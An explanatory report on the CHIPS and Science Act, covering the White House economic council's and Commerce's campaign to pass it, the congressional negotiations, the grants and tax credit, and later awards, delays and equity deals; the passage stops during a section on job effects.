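# The White House National Economic Council's push to pass the CHIPS and Science Act

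## Background: a chip programme without money, and the council that took it up

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Joe Biden signed on 9 August 2022, is a United States law that pays companies to build semiconductor factories in the country. Congress had created its main subsidy programme nineteen months earlier, in a defence law, but had given it no money. The Department of Commerce and the National Economic Council (NEC) led the administration's campaign to fund it. Commerce, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, would run the programme. The NEC, which Brian Deese directed in 2021 and 2022, is the White House office that coordinates economic policy across the government and advises the president. The final Act combined $52.7 billion in spending with a tax credit for chip factories and limits on what subsidised firms may build in China.

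### Where the factories went

A fab, short for fabrication facility, is a factory that makes chips. Its machines place transistors and other microscopic components on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into dies, tests them and seals each one in a package that lets it connect to a phone, a car or a missile. Different fabs often handle different stages, so unfinished chips cross borders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). American companies still lead in designing chips and building fab equipment, but they have lost ground in fabrication.

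*Frequently Asked Questions* (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023), a briefing on the Act for members of Congress, put the American share of world fabrication capacity at about 36% in 1990 and about 10% in 2020. The Congressional Research Service later gave 37% for 1990 and about 10% for 2022. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Analysis for CHIPS Act and BIA Briefing*, prepared for a session with lawmakers, Raimondo used a slightly higher recent figure of 12%. Because most new fabs were built elsewhere, the American share could fall this far without the country closing any of its own.

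They went to East Asia partly because governments there subsidised both the construction and the running of fabs, and operating costs were lower. Many American firms also went "fabless", keeping the design work and paying foundries, factories that make other companies' chips, to manufacture them. Most of these foundries were in East Asia, close to the electronics makers that bought the chips. Sargent and colleagues list these causes without ranking them, but their relative importance matters for the policy, because an American grant can offset a Taiwanese or Korean one but does much less to change where the customers are.

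Production of leading-edge chips, those made with the newest processes, was even more concentrated. The administration's June 2021 supply-chain review put Taiwan's share at 92%, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging*, a summary of the review by the law firm King & Spalding. The United States had none of the most advanced capacity. A war, an earthquake or a trade dispute in one small region could therefore stop supplies used by almost every American industry, including weapons makers. The Pentagon could not solve the problem with its own orders, because defence makes up only 1–2% of the American chip market by Commerce's count.

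Many in Congress were also thinking about China. The Chinese government had spent roughly $150 billion on its chip industry by the time Sargent and colleagues wrote, and it aimed to dominate chip design and production by 2030. But Chinese companies still made mostly generic chips, and their fabs were at least a generation behind.

### The shortage

The decline had been going on for thirty years before the pandemic made it a political emergency. In the spring of 2020 carmakers expected sales to collapse and cancelled chip orders. People stuck at home bought laptops, game consoles and other electronics, and the makers of those products took the capacity that the carmakers had given up. Car sales recovered within months, but the carmakers now had to wait behind other customers. Fabs take years to build, so nobody could add much capacity in time.

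The U.S. Department of Commerce estimated that demand for chips in 2021 was as much as 17% higher than in 2019, with no matching rise in supply. Carmakers built 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year because of the shortage, which reduced American output by about $240 billion. Commerce compiled these figures to persuade Congress and took some of its damage estimates from consultancies, so they are best read as the upper end of a plausible range.

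In a survey that the Commerce Department began in September 2021, the median manufacturer had about five days' supply of chips in stock, down from 40 days before the pandemic. A factory with five days' supply has to stop almost as soon as its supplier does. *Bumps, bipartisanship in long fight for semiconductor bill*, an Associated Press article carried by the Indianapolis Business Journal, gives the same two numbers but calls them averages.

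The shortage and the dependence on Taiwan were separate problems, though officials often used both in the same argument. Cars run largely on mature chips, made with older processes, whereas Taiwan had a near-monopoly on leading-edge ones. A new fab would also open too late to relieve a shortage in 2021. Biden conceded this in February 2021, in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden at Signing of an Executive Order* (2021): "we all recognize that the particular problem won't be solved immediately." The shortage did demonstrate, through idle car plants and higher prices, the harm a larger interruption might cause.

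### Authorised but not funded

Congress usually pays for a new programme in two steps. It first passes an authorisation, which creates the programme or permits spending on it, and then an appropriation, which provides the money. Until the appropriation passes, the department in charge has legal powers but no money for the programme.

Congress authorised the CHIPS for America programme in the defence authorisation law for the 2021 fiscal year, which took effect on 1 January 2021, but had not yet given the Commerce Department, which Raimondo would later lead, any money for it. The law empowered the Secretary of Commerce to use grants, loans and loan guarantees to support the building and equipping of fabs and of plants for testing and packaging chips. The Secretary could also pay for worker training and some of a plant's running costs. Other provisions covered research and a fund for joint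 work with allied countries.

Funding the chip programme required another bill. When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, they can send both to a conference committee, a panel of members from each chamber that negotiates one text for both to vote on. Most bills in the Senate need 60 votes out of 100 to end debate. Democrats held 50 seats in 2021, so a chip bill would need at least ten Republican senators unless it went through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by simple majority. Democrats used reconciliation in March 2021 to pass Biden's $1.9 trillion coronavirus relief package without a Republican vote.

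### What the NEC can and cannot do

President Bill Clinton set up the NEC by executive order on 25 January 1993. *Establishment of the National Economic Council* (White House, 1993) gave the council four functions: to coordinate economic policy-making, to coordinate economic advice to the president, to keep decisions and programmes in line with the president's goals, and to monitor how departments carry them out. The president chairs the council. Its members include the vice president, most of the cabinet's economic secretaries and the budget director, and a staff under the Assistant to the President for Economic Policy does the daily work. Deese held both that title and the directorship, according to the signature block of a February 2022 supply-chain report (Sullivan and Deese, 2022).

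Clinton's order gives the council leverage inside the executive branch by requiring every department to coordinate economic policy through it and to give it information on request. But the council has no programme budget, and Clinton left the Treasury secretary as the senior economic official and the budget director as the senior budget official. Only Congress can appropriate money, and it had assigned the chip awards to the Secretary of Commerce.

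So Deese could bring departments to a common position, get the president's time for an issue, and call in executives and lawmakers to press the case. Meeting readouts and briefing transcripts from this kind of work show who called whom together, and on what subject, but they rarely show whose argument changed a vote.

### The administration takes up the goal

The push began in the Oval Office on 24 February 2021, when Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met eight senators and three House members from both parties. The White House's *Remarks by President Biden During a Meeting with a Bipartisan Group* (2021) gives that date and a start time of 2:12 p.m., though the Associated Press dates the meeting to 25 February. Wilner (2021), in *In-Town Pool Reports of February 24, 2021*, reported to the press corps from outside the room during the meeting, and Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas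 Republican who attended, issued a press release about it the same day.

The lawmakers came to ask for the missing appropriation. Senator John Cornyn, another Texas Republican and a sponsor of the original chip legislation, called the work "shovel-ready" and told reporters that China was building 17 fabs while the United States was in the early stages of building one, in Arizona. Wilner reported Cornyn as saying that Biden had answered "we're all in". According to the IBJ, Biden supported the request but also wanted to strengthen supply chains more broadly.

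Later that afternoon Biden signed an executive order doing so. He also put a first price on the chip programme, saying that Congress had authorised it but that $37 billion was still needed in the short term. The order commissioned a 100-day review of four supply chains (chips, large batteries, critical minerals and medicines) and is the clearest statement of the NEC's formal role (Federal Register, 2021). Deese, as economic policy assistant, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, were to coordinate the review. The Secretary of Commerce was to write the chip report, with recommendations, and submit it to the president through them. They were to review it and attach a cover memorandum summarising all four reports and adding any overall recommendations.

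By April the request had grown to $50 billion for chip manufacturing and research, as part of Biden's $2 trillion infrastructure proposal, according to Doubleday (2021), in *Biden meets with CEOs to push $50B semiconductor plan*. On the 12th Deese and Sullivan hosted a virtual meeting with executives from 19 companies, with Raimondo taking part and Biden joining briefly, Fortune's *In call with CEOs, Biden doubles down* (2021) reported. The chief executives of General Motors, Ford and Alphabet attended, so the guests included large chip buyers as well as the manufacturers that stood to receive the subsidies. Biden told the executives about a letter of support that had arrived that day from 23 senators and 42 House members of both parties, UPI (2021) reported. Placing the money in the infrastructure proposal gave it prominence, but also tied a cause that had Republican support to a much larger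 Democratic agenda.

The administration published the results of the review on 8 June 2021. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2021) recommended that Congress support "at least $50 billion" in investments to advance domestic chip manufacturing and research. According to King & Spalding's summary, Commerce's chapter of the review called for at least $50 billion for the unfunded CHIPS for America provisions of the defence law. The fact sheet also requested a separate $50 billion for a new Commerce programme to strengthen supply chains for a range of critical products.

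Deese and Sullivan called cabinet members together that morning to discuss the findings, and the group also discussed a bipartisan bill to put more than $50 billion into chips, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021). Deese's deputy, Sameera Fazili, then presented the review to reporters with Peter Harrell of the National Security Council. Harrell repeated the request for at least $50 billion and said it would cover both leading-edge chips and mature chips of the kind carmakers lacked. He said foreign companies could compete for the incentives alongside American ones. Including them was almost unavoidable if the aim was to bring leading-edge production to the United States, since foreign companies did most of it.

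The NEC's documented role at this stage was to organise and advocate. It ran the review jointly with the National Security Council, passed the Commerce Department's recommendations to the president, and made the case to executives, the cabinet and the press. Commerce did the detailed work on chips, and the White House did not credit the $50 billion figure to any one office.

Fazili said that day that the bottlenecks were "good problems to be having" and should resolve themselves in the next few months (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, 2021). But in September Deese and Raimondo were still meeting with the chip industry about the shortage, and Commerce was starting the survey that would find five days of stock.

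The long-term request fared better. On 8 June, the day the review came out, the Senate passed its own broad bill, the United States Innovation and Competition Act (USICA), which included the chip money.

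## How the bill passed, June 2021 to August 2022

### Two rival bills

The Senate passed USICA by 68 votes to 32, according to Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Tuesday, June 8, 2021* (2021). Nineteen Republicans voted for it. One was Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, though he called the bill incomplete because it did not include more of his party's amendments, as PBS's *Senate passes bill to boost U.S. tech industry to counter rivals* reported.

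The $52 billion for chips made up about a fifth of the package. Much of the rest came from the Endless Frontier Act, a plan by Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Indiana Republican Todd Young to expand the National Science Foundation (NSF) and have it develop strategic technologies. In *Long-Awaited ‘CHIPS and Science Act’ Headed to Biden Following Congressional Drama*, Thomas (2022) blames the slow progress largely on Schumer's decision in early 2021 to attach the chip money to this larger plan. The chip money had enough support in both parties to help the rest pass, but it then had to wait while Congress argued about the rest.

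House Democrats resented having had no part in writing USICA, Schumer's former policy director Gerry Petrella recalled in Statecraft's *How to Pass the CHIPS and Science Act*. Informal talks between the chambers produced no agreement. Near the end of 2021, Schumer's office threatened to attach USICA to the annual defence bill, which would have made it much harder for the House to add its own provisions. Senate Republicans disliked the idea as much as House Democrats did, and the leaders of both chambers agreed to hold a formal conference. Congress rarely holds these now, partly because the Senate can spend days or weeks debating whether to start one.

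The House still needed a bill to take into the conference. Members introduced the America COMPETES Act on 25 January 2022, according to the chip industry's trade association (SEMI, *House Passes CHIPS Funding; Conference with Senate Last Remaining Legislative Hurdle*). The House passed it ten days later by 222 votes to 210, with only one Republican in favour and one Democrat against (Ambrose, 2022, *House Passes COMPETES Act, Setting Up Negotiations With Senate*; Thomas). The bill had the same $52 billion for chips, but also $45 billion for supply chains and $8 billion to help developing countries deal with climate change, according to The Washington Times (2022). Republicans said Democrats had shut them out of the drafting.

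The White House stayed mostly in the background during these months, while Biden worked on infrastructure and a large domestic spending plan. Federal departments disagreed about the science half of the bill. Chris Slevin, a deputy assistant to Biden who negotiated the bill for the White House, told Goetzel about friction between the Energy and Commerce departments and over the NSF's bigger role. White House staff met agency leaders several times a week for months, partly to assure the Energy Department that the NSF would not take over its work. Clinton's order set up the NEC to settle such disputes, but Slevin does not say which White House office ran the meetings.

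In April 2022 Raimondo, Sullivan, Deputy Defence Secretary Kathleen Hicks and the NSF's director briefed members of both chambers. They asked Congress to begin the formal conference and name its members that week, according to a White House readout. The conference first met in public in May.

### The campaign

By then the administration was lobbying much harder. From March 2022 a group of senior aides met every Thursday morning to plan how to pass the bill. Deese and Raimondo attended, along with Ron Klain, the White House chief of staff, and Louisa Terrell, who ran its relations with Congress. Sullivan sometimes joined. The IBJ described these meetings in the fullest account of the campaign, based on interviews with 11 administration and congressional officials, most of them anonymous.

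The White House recorded 85 meetings and events with companies and other interested groups from January through July 2022. Many of the guests bought chips or sold equipment. They were useful advocates because a carmaker or a medical device company could ask for more American chips without seeking a subsidy for itself. Raimondo counted 250 meetings with businesses and outside groups over 18 months, and about 300 meetings or calls with lawmakers. These figures all come from the administration and measure its effort, not the number of votes it won.

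Intel's plans in Ohio gave the campaign a deadline. The company had announced a $20 billion investment near Columbus, on a site that could eventually hold eight plants, but its full commitment depended on the bill. Biden praised the project in the State of the Union address in March. In late June Intel said it would postpone the groundbreaking because Congress had not passed the bill. The chipmakers STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries announced a factory in France on 11 July, and Raimondo cited it as proof that other countries were moving faster. According to *Democrats stress national security as computer chips bill stalls* (Freking, 2022), Raimondo and Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin told congressional leaders that chip companies needed "concrete in the ground" by the autumn.

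Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had voted for USICA, doubted the deadline because Congress could attach the chip money to another bill before the end of the year. Intel also had an interest in making delay look harmful. But companies were choosing sites that summer, and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, argued that they would not reverse those choices if American money arrived later.

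The administration also recruited former Trump officials to call Republicans. They included Robert Lighthizer, the trade representative, and H.R. McMaster and Robert O'Brien, both national security advisers. Raimondo called Mike Pompeo, Trump's secretary of state, without an introduction. By her account, Pompeo said he was "always happy to help a fellow Italian".

### McConnell's threat

At the Thursday meeting on 30 June, the aides worried that McConnell might block the bill to stop a reconciliation package Democrats were preparing. The package combined climate spending, health measures and tax increases, and Democrats could pass it without Republicans. The aides decided to treat any such threat as a "false choice" and keep working with the Republicans who supported the chip money. Deese recalled the mood as "We're going to keep our heads down and drive forward."

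Hours later McConnell wrote on Twitter that there would be "no bipartisan USICA" while Democrats pursued the partisan bill. He had voted for USICA and supported the chip subsidies, but was using USICA as leverage to stop the partisan bill. Republicans stopped negotiating. Schumer called dozens of corporate leaders and asked them to lobby Republican senators, according to the Press Herald. He did not expect the senators to defy McConnell, but thought they might tell McConnell how much they wanted USICA.

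Accounts differ on how close the conference had been to a deal. Axios' *Scoop* reported that negotiators had settled only 12% of the differences between the two bills. But Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought that without McConnell's threat they would have had a final text ready to sign in July. Raimondo said they were on the "5-yard line". These accounts could be compatible, because the conference had largely agreed on the science provisions while the worst disputes were over trade and foreign relations. Negotiators had already missed their own end-of-June target for agreeing on principles, so McConnell was not the only cause of delay.

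McConnell proposed two alternatives on 12 July. The House could pass USICA unchanged, or both chambers could pass the chip money by itself. Steny Hoyer, the House majority leader, rejected the first, saying, "You might as well eliminate the House." Raimondo backed the second. "Cleave off the CHIPS and pass it," she told Axios, though she said the administration still wanted the broader bill later. She also wanted Congress to pass the manufacturing tax credit, which both parties supported, along with the grants.

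On 13 July Schumer and Cantwell invited all 100 senators to a classified briefing. About 60 came, split evenly between the parties. Raimondo, Hicks and Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, spent nearly two hours with them and took 30 to 40 questions, according to TIME's *How a Closed-Door National Security Briefing Convinced Senators*. Haines described what might happen if China moved against Taiwan. Hicks told the senators that companies in Asia tested and packaged 98% of the chips the Pentagon bought.

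After the briefing, Raimondo made a slightly larger offer. She said lawmakers were "coalescing around a CHIPS-plus kind of a bill" and that the administration would be "very supportive" (Dillon and Cahlink, 2022, *Biden admin pushes slimmed-down innovation bill*). "CHIPS-plus" meant the chip money plus whatever else both parties could accept quickly.

The next day Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat whose vote his party needed for reconciliation, made it known that he largely opposed the party's spending and tax plans and would support only a narrow health care bill. The package that McConnell had set out to stop now looked dead.

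### How the science came back

For a few days Congress seemed likely to pass little more than the chip funding, but senators then put back nearly 1,000 pages. Cantwell's aides started with the science provisions that the conference had mostly agreed on, filled the remaining gaps with what they guessed all sides would accept, and went through the result with Republican staff on 17 July. Roll Call's *How the ‘chips-plus’ bill grew by nearly 1,000 pages* describes this work in detail.

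On the evening of 18 July Young and Kyrsten Sinema, an Arizona Democrat, gathered sympathetic senators in the Capitol. Some Democrats feared that additions would defeat the chip money, but Cantwell had counted at least five senators who said they would not vote for it without the science provisions. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the senior Republican on her committee, was among those who opposed passing the chip money alone. According to a person cited in Axios' *How the Senate's CHIPS-plus bill ballooned by billions* (2022) who knew what Republicans had said in private, a chips-only bill, which was the administration's fallback offer, might not have reached 60 votes.

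On 19 July, Schumer used a procedural vote on whether to take up the bill to test support for the larger version. The motion passed 64–34 with 16 Republican votes, and he added the science provisions. They authorised $102 billion over five years for the NSF and Commerce's research work, including $81 billion for the NSF, but later Congresses would still have to appropriate the money. Wicker's state benefited from a rule reserving 20% of the NSF funds for places that usually win few research grants. House Democrats won $1 billion in authorised grants for distressed communities, much less than they had first asked for.

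Petrella called the result the "lowest common denominator". House Democrats would not accept the Senate's trade provisions or some of its immigration and research restrictions, and there was no time to negotiate them before the August recess and the autumn election campaign. Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, objected strongly to losing rules he had written to protect American research from foreign governments. He voted for the bill anyway, and Schumer proposed a second bill for some of the provisions that had been cut.

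Deese's best-documented appearance in these weeks was on 25 July, when he ran a meeting between Biden and business and labour leaders. Biden, who had COVID-19, joined by video. The White House transcript shows that Deese presented the security case before the economic case and chose the speakers for each. Jim Taiclet, who ran the weapons maker Lockheed Martin, said that every Javelin anti-tank missile needed more than 250 microprocessors. Hicks and Sullivan followed, then Raimondo on jobs and investment, then the head of the medical device company Medtronic. The meeting let the public hear from companies that buy chips two days before the final Senate vote. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama, where Lockheed builds the Javelin, still voted no.

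### The votes and the Manchin deal

The Senate passed the CHIPS and Science Act on 27 July 2022 by 64 votes to 33, with 17 Republicans in favour. Thirty-two Republicans voted against it, many of them worried that its limits on investment in China were too weak. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, also voted against it because he objected to subsidising profitable companies.

Four hours later Manchin and Schumer announced that they had agreed on a reconciliation package after all. It included $369 billion for climate and energy and a 15% minimum tax on corporations. Senate Republicans had already voted on the chip bill, but the House had not. That night House Republican leaders urged their members to vote against it in retaliation, Fortune (2022) reported. Raimondo arranged to meet the Congressional Progressive Caucus the next day to win over undecided Democrats, whose votes now mattered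 more. The House could not safely amend the bill, since any change would have sent it back to the Senate, where Republicans felt cheated.

The House passed the bill on 28 July by 243 votes to 187. Twenty-four Republicans voted in favour, as did every Democrat except Sara Jacobs of California, who voted "present", according to EY's *House clears $280 billion 'Chips-Plus' bill for President's signature, 243-187* (2022). Slevin thinks another 10 to 15 Republicans would have voted yes without the Manchin news. He suggested a total "in the forties", though his estimate adds up to 39 at most. The bill would still have passed, by 219 to 211, if all 24 Republicans had voted against it. Biden signed it on 9 August.

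Senator Cornyn accused Democrats of "betrayal" and said they had told Republicans one thing and done another. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the senior Republican on the House Science Committee, had helped shape the bill and said he supported its contents. He voted against it because of the reconciliation deal and said he was "frankly disgusted". He also complained that Democrats had shut House Republicans out once talks resumed. Senate Democratic aides replied that they had sent House Republicans the text on 18 July and never received any comments.

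Administration officials credited a deep coalition and their own persistence. They had never accepted McConnell's condition, and Democratic leaders had publicly rejected it, so nobody had good reason to think the party had traded its climate bill for the chip bill. Cornyn's grievance makes more sense as one about Manchin, because Republicans had voted for the chip bill believing the climate bill was dead and learned otherwise the same day.

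### What moved the votes, and who deserves the credit

Raimondo called the classified briefing one of the "turning points" and said it swayed undecided senators. Manchin's apparent refusal came a day later, so the dates alone cannot establish which mattered more. McConnell had begun to soften his position on 12 July, before either event.

Republicans' statements at the time suggest that they backed the bill mostly because of Manchin. On the day of the briefing, Tillis was still waiting to see the price of the Democrats' package before he decided. On 17 July Cornyn wrote that shrinking the package would "green light" the chip bill. The briefing probably did more to expand the bill than to win Republican votes. Cantwell remembered senators asking afterwards why the country could not fall behind in other technologies if it could fall behind in chips, and several then insisted on the science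 provisions.

On 26 July McConnell said Pompeo had persuaded him. TIME dates Raimondo's request to Pompeo to the end of July, about two weeks after McConnell had offered to pass the chip money alone. Pompeo's call may have settled McConnell's vote, but it cannot explain that earlier offer. Thanking Pompeo was also more comfortable for a Republican leader than thanking a Democratic cabinet secretary.

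Republican support had changed little in a year, from 19 votes for USICA to 17 for the final bill, so in the Senate the campaign mainly held together an existing majority. Slevin credits Young and Cornyn with keeping Republican votes together, although Thomas says Cornyn also carried out McConnell's threat. Bruce Andrews, who ran government affairs at Intel, also praises the two senators in ChinaTalk's *Chips Act Lore + a Department of Competitiveness*. He traces the whole idea to Pompeo's earlier effort to bring the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to Arizona, when the company asked for help with its higher costs in the United States.

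Petrella gives most of the credit to the committees. He argues that party leaders negotiate the large terms but committee members and their staff write the laws, and that every part of this one had come through a committee. He worked for Schumer and often argues that Congress functions better than people think, so he is not a neutral witness. He also misremembers the Senate vote as taking place in mid-July. But the way Cantwell's staff rebuilt the science provisions supports his view, as does Schumer's praise for Cantwell and Wicker in the Congressional Record (2022). Petrella mentions neither Deese nor Raimondo.

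Within the administration, the evidence for Raimondo's role in passing the bill is much stronger than the evidence for the NEC's. Journalists at the time described her as leading the effort in Congress, and several reported her offers and calls as she made them. Deese helped plan strategy, courted companies and ran the president's meeting. ABC 17 News called him the "critical policy negotiator" for Biden's team, but it was referring to his role in all the major bills of that summer.

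First-hand accounts from Deese's staff are scarce. Equitable Growth's *Sameera Fazili*, a biography of his deputy, credits her with a leading role in passing the Act and two other major laws, but this describes her career more than the negotiation. Ronnie Chatterji, who later coordinated the Act from the NEC, was still Commerce's chief economist during the push to pass it. In Statecraft's *How to Allocate $52 Billion in CHIPS Funding*, he said that his office at Commerce had been a "war room" on supply chains and that he moved to the White House only as the bill was passing.

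## The $52.7 billion and the manufacturing tax credit

### What the money was for

Of the Act's $52.7 billion, $39 billion was for manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research, both under the Commerce Department. The research money covered a national semiconductor technology centre, work on advanced packaging and up to three manufacturing institutes, according to Sargent and colleagues. The remaining $2.7 billion was for other funds: $2 billion for defence, $500 million for work with allied countries and $200 million for training.

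Reports of the bill's cost ranged from $52.7 billion to $280 billion because they counted different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $52.7 billion | Appropriations for chips |
| $54.2 billion | The chip money plus $1.5 billion for wireless supply chains |
| $79.3 billion | The expected increase in federal deficits from 2022 to 2031 |
| About $280 billion | The deficit figure plus about $200 billion that the Act authorised, mostly for research |

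The $79.3 billion comes from the Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of H.R. 4346* (2022). The office expected the government to spend $50.5 billion of the chip money by 2031, along with $1.4 billion on wireless technology and $3.1 billion on research facilities, mainly Energy Department laboratories. It also expected the tax credit to reduce revenue by $24.3 billion. Science spending makes up most of the $280 billion, but the Act only authorised it.

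### How a company gets an award

Commerce set up a CHIPS Program Office within its National Institute of Standards and Technology to choose who received the incentives, and invited applications for commercial fabs in February 2023. Companies had to show that they could pay for a substantial part of the project themselves and that state and local governments supported it. Those seeking more than $150 million also needed a plan to give plant and construction workers access to childcare. The office received 692 statements of intent but only 92 full applications by the June 2024 deadline, according to *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025).

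If an application looked likely to succeed, the office signed a preliminary memorandum of terms, which named an amount but did not oblige the government to pay it. Officials then investigated the proposal (due diligence) and negotiated a final contract. Under the contract, each company spends its own money first, and Commerce reimburses it as it reaches agreed milestones. The last of these milestones is due in October 2033.

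Commerce awarded the money slowly. It signed its first preliminary terms in December 2023 and announced its first final award, $123 million for Polar Semiconductor, in September 2024, more than two years after Biden signed the Act. It announced the other 18 awards between Donald Trump's election that November and his inauguration in January. The economist Chodorow-Reich thinks the childcare and recruitment conditions probably contributed to the delay (*Comments and Discussion*, 2025).

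### How the tax credit works

A company can claim the manufacturing tax credit on its tax return, without competing for it, if its plant mainly produces chips or the equipment for making them. It can do so whether or not Commerce has given it an award. The credit is a fixed share of the cost of tangible property, such as machinery, that is integral to running the plant. It excludes chip design, and the trade association SEMI has asked Congress to add design and the materials that chipmakers use.

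An ordinary tax credit does little for a company that owes little tax, so Congress let companies treat the manufacturing credit as tax already paid and get a refund if it exceeds their tax bill. A company that claims too much must return the excess and usually pay a 20% penalty, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §48D*, a copy of the law with a summary.

A plant qualifies only if construction begins by 31 December 2026. The credit is 25% for property that goes into service from 2023 to 2025 and 35% for property that goes into service later. A company that began building a fab in 2024, expecting 25%, will therefore get 35% on the machines it puts into service in 2027, so the increase rewards a decision it had already made.

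The idea for the manufacturing tax credit came from the Senate, where Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed a credit in 2021 in a separate bill, the Facilitating American-Built Semiconductors Act. They traced the credit to that bill in an August 2026 joint statement, which Leddy reported in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*. The credit appeared as section 107 of the text that the Senate Commerce Committee posted on 20 July 2022, a day after the test vote. Published accounts of the campaign do not describe any particular role for the NEC in designing it.

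In March 2025 Trump told Congress, "You should get rid of the CHIP Act." Four months later he signed a Republican reconciliation law that increased the Act's tax credit to 35%.

### What a $10 billion plant would receive

Commerce awarded Samsung a grant of about $4.7 billion towards a $37 billion investment in Texas, or 12.8%. If a company building a fab with $10 billion of qualifying cost also won a grant at that rate, it would receive $1.28 billion.

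| | At the original 25% | At today's 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | $2.50 billion | $3.50 billion |
| Grant | $1.28 billion | $1.28 billion |
| Total federal support | $3.78 billion | $4.78 billion |
| Cost left to the company | $6.22 billion | $5.22 billion |

The table assumes that the grant does not reduce the cost on which the company figures its credit. According to Athena Tax's *§48D — Advanced manufacturing investment credit*, the law applies the percentage to the property's "basis," the amount the owner is treated as having paid for tax purposes. The definition includes no rule on grants, so general tax rules determine whether a grant reduces the basis. If it did, the company would claim 35% of $8.72 billion, or about $3.05 billion, and total support would fall to $4.33 billion. State and local incentives would add to the total in either case.

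At the higher rate, the credit is worth almost three times as much as the grant, yet the campaign in Congress was mostly about the grants. The credit may also cost far more than Congress expected. At 25%, the budget office's estimate of $24.3 billion implies roughly $100 billion of qualifying investment. Companies have since announced more than $825 billion of American chip projects, according to *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026), an article in the South Korean outlet iNews24. Companies may never build some of those projects, and others may not qualify. But if even $200 billion qualified at 35%, the credit would cost $70 billion, more than the entire chip appropriation.

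### Awards and delays

By the end of January 2025, Commerce had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans to two of them. Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung received more than four-fifths of the grant money. About 59% of the total was for leading-edge logic chips, the processors that run computers and phones, and 20% was for leading-edge memory. Only 10% was for current-generation and mature chips, including the kind that carmakers lacked in 2021. The awards therefore did much more to reduce the dependence on Taiwan than to address the shortage that had made the subject urgent.

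Another 12 companies had preliminary terms but no final award as of June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Together they stood to receive about $1.6 billion, nearly half of it for the chipmaker Wolfspeed.

Many of the projects are running late. Intel's Ohio plant, which had given the 2022 campaign its deadline, was due to open in 2026. In February 2025 Intel delayed the opening to 2030, citing business needs and market demand, and that July it repeated that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. Intel was still building the plant in June 2026. Micron moved the opening of its first New York fab from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030. The county government blamed shortages of labour and supplies, though Micron also needed a federal environmental review because it planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands.

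TSMC had trouble finding workers in Arizona who could install its equipment, and its first fab there was delayed from 2024 to 2025. It postponed its second fab partly because it did not know how much federal money it would get. By late 2025 it was reportedly bringing that fab forward from 2028 to 2027, and an executive attributed the change to demand for AI chips.

Slow payments therefore explain only part of the delay, because a subsidy lowers the cost of building a fab but the owner still needs customers for the chips. Intel and TSMC both had large awards, but Intel slowed down because it lacked customers, while TSMC sped up because it had them.

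### From grants to government shareholdings

The Trump administration thought Biden's officials had paid too much. On 31 March 2025 the president created the U.S. Investment Accelerator, an office within Commerce, to run the programme and negotiate better deals. In June Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce secretary, told senators that "4% or less" of a project's value was a more appropriate share. Only two of the 40 projects had awards of 5% or less.

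TSMC and Micron got below 4% by promising to invest more, without giving up money, and Micron received another $275 million. By July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly cancelled or cut.

Intel's deal changed the most. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay out $8.9 billion in exchange for 9.9% of the company. Of this, $5.7 billion came from Intel's fab award and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a defence programme for secure chips that the Act also funded. The government can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51%. Intel's finance chief said the arrangement was meant to discourage the company from selling that business.

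The public got an asset that could rise in value but gave up some control. Intel no longer has to meet the construction milestones in its original fab contract, so Commerce can no longer withhold the money if the Ohio plant is delayed further. Intel also warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might undo the agreement.

The administration has not asked every recipient for shares. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it. In January 2026, however, Commerce issued a non-binding letter of intent offering USA Rare Earth $277 million in direct funding and a loan of up to $1.3 billion, also in return for equity. The offer extended the new approach from a chipmaker to a minerals company.

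### The deadline at the end of 2026

Congress had not extended the tax credit's construction deadline by the beginning of December 2026. On 19 November, Senators Cornyn and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill to extend the deadline by five years, which went to the Senate Finance Committee, 박 reported. Their states have large Samsung and TSMC plants. Crapo and Wyden, the committee's senior Republican and Democrat, had already called for an extension in August.

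The bill has support in both parties but little time. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards a year-end package that would keep the government open. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Thune said the package could include the annual defence and farm bills. Negotiators had not yet released a text.

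Pat Gelsinger, who ran Intel during the 2022 campaign, wants the credit to last until 2032. He argues that a long guarantee attracts more new investment than a high rate that soon expires, because choosing a site, getting permits and building a fab take years. The libertarian Cato Institute wants Congress to let the credit lapse. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, calls it a data-centre subsidy and argues that letting it expire is the easiest way to stop subsidising the AI boom. TSMC's decision to speed up in Arizona supports this argument somewhat, since a company with eager customers needs public money less. The argument is weaker for mature chips, because some large manufacturers plan to make fewer of them as they turn to more advanced ones.

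### Did the Act create jobs?

Erten and colleagues made the first academic estimate. They measured how chip employment changed in counties that stood to gain from the Act and subtracted the change in counties that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. They did this in two ways:

- They compared 149 counties that already had chip facilities with other counties that had high-tech employers but no chip producers. The first group gained about 110 extra chip jobs per county, or 12.7%.
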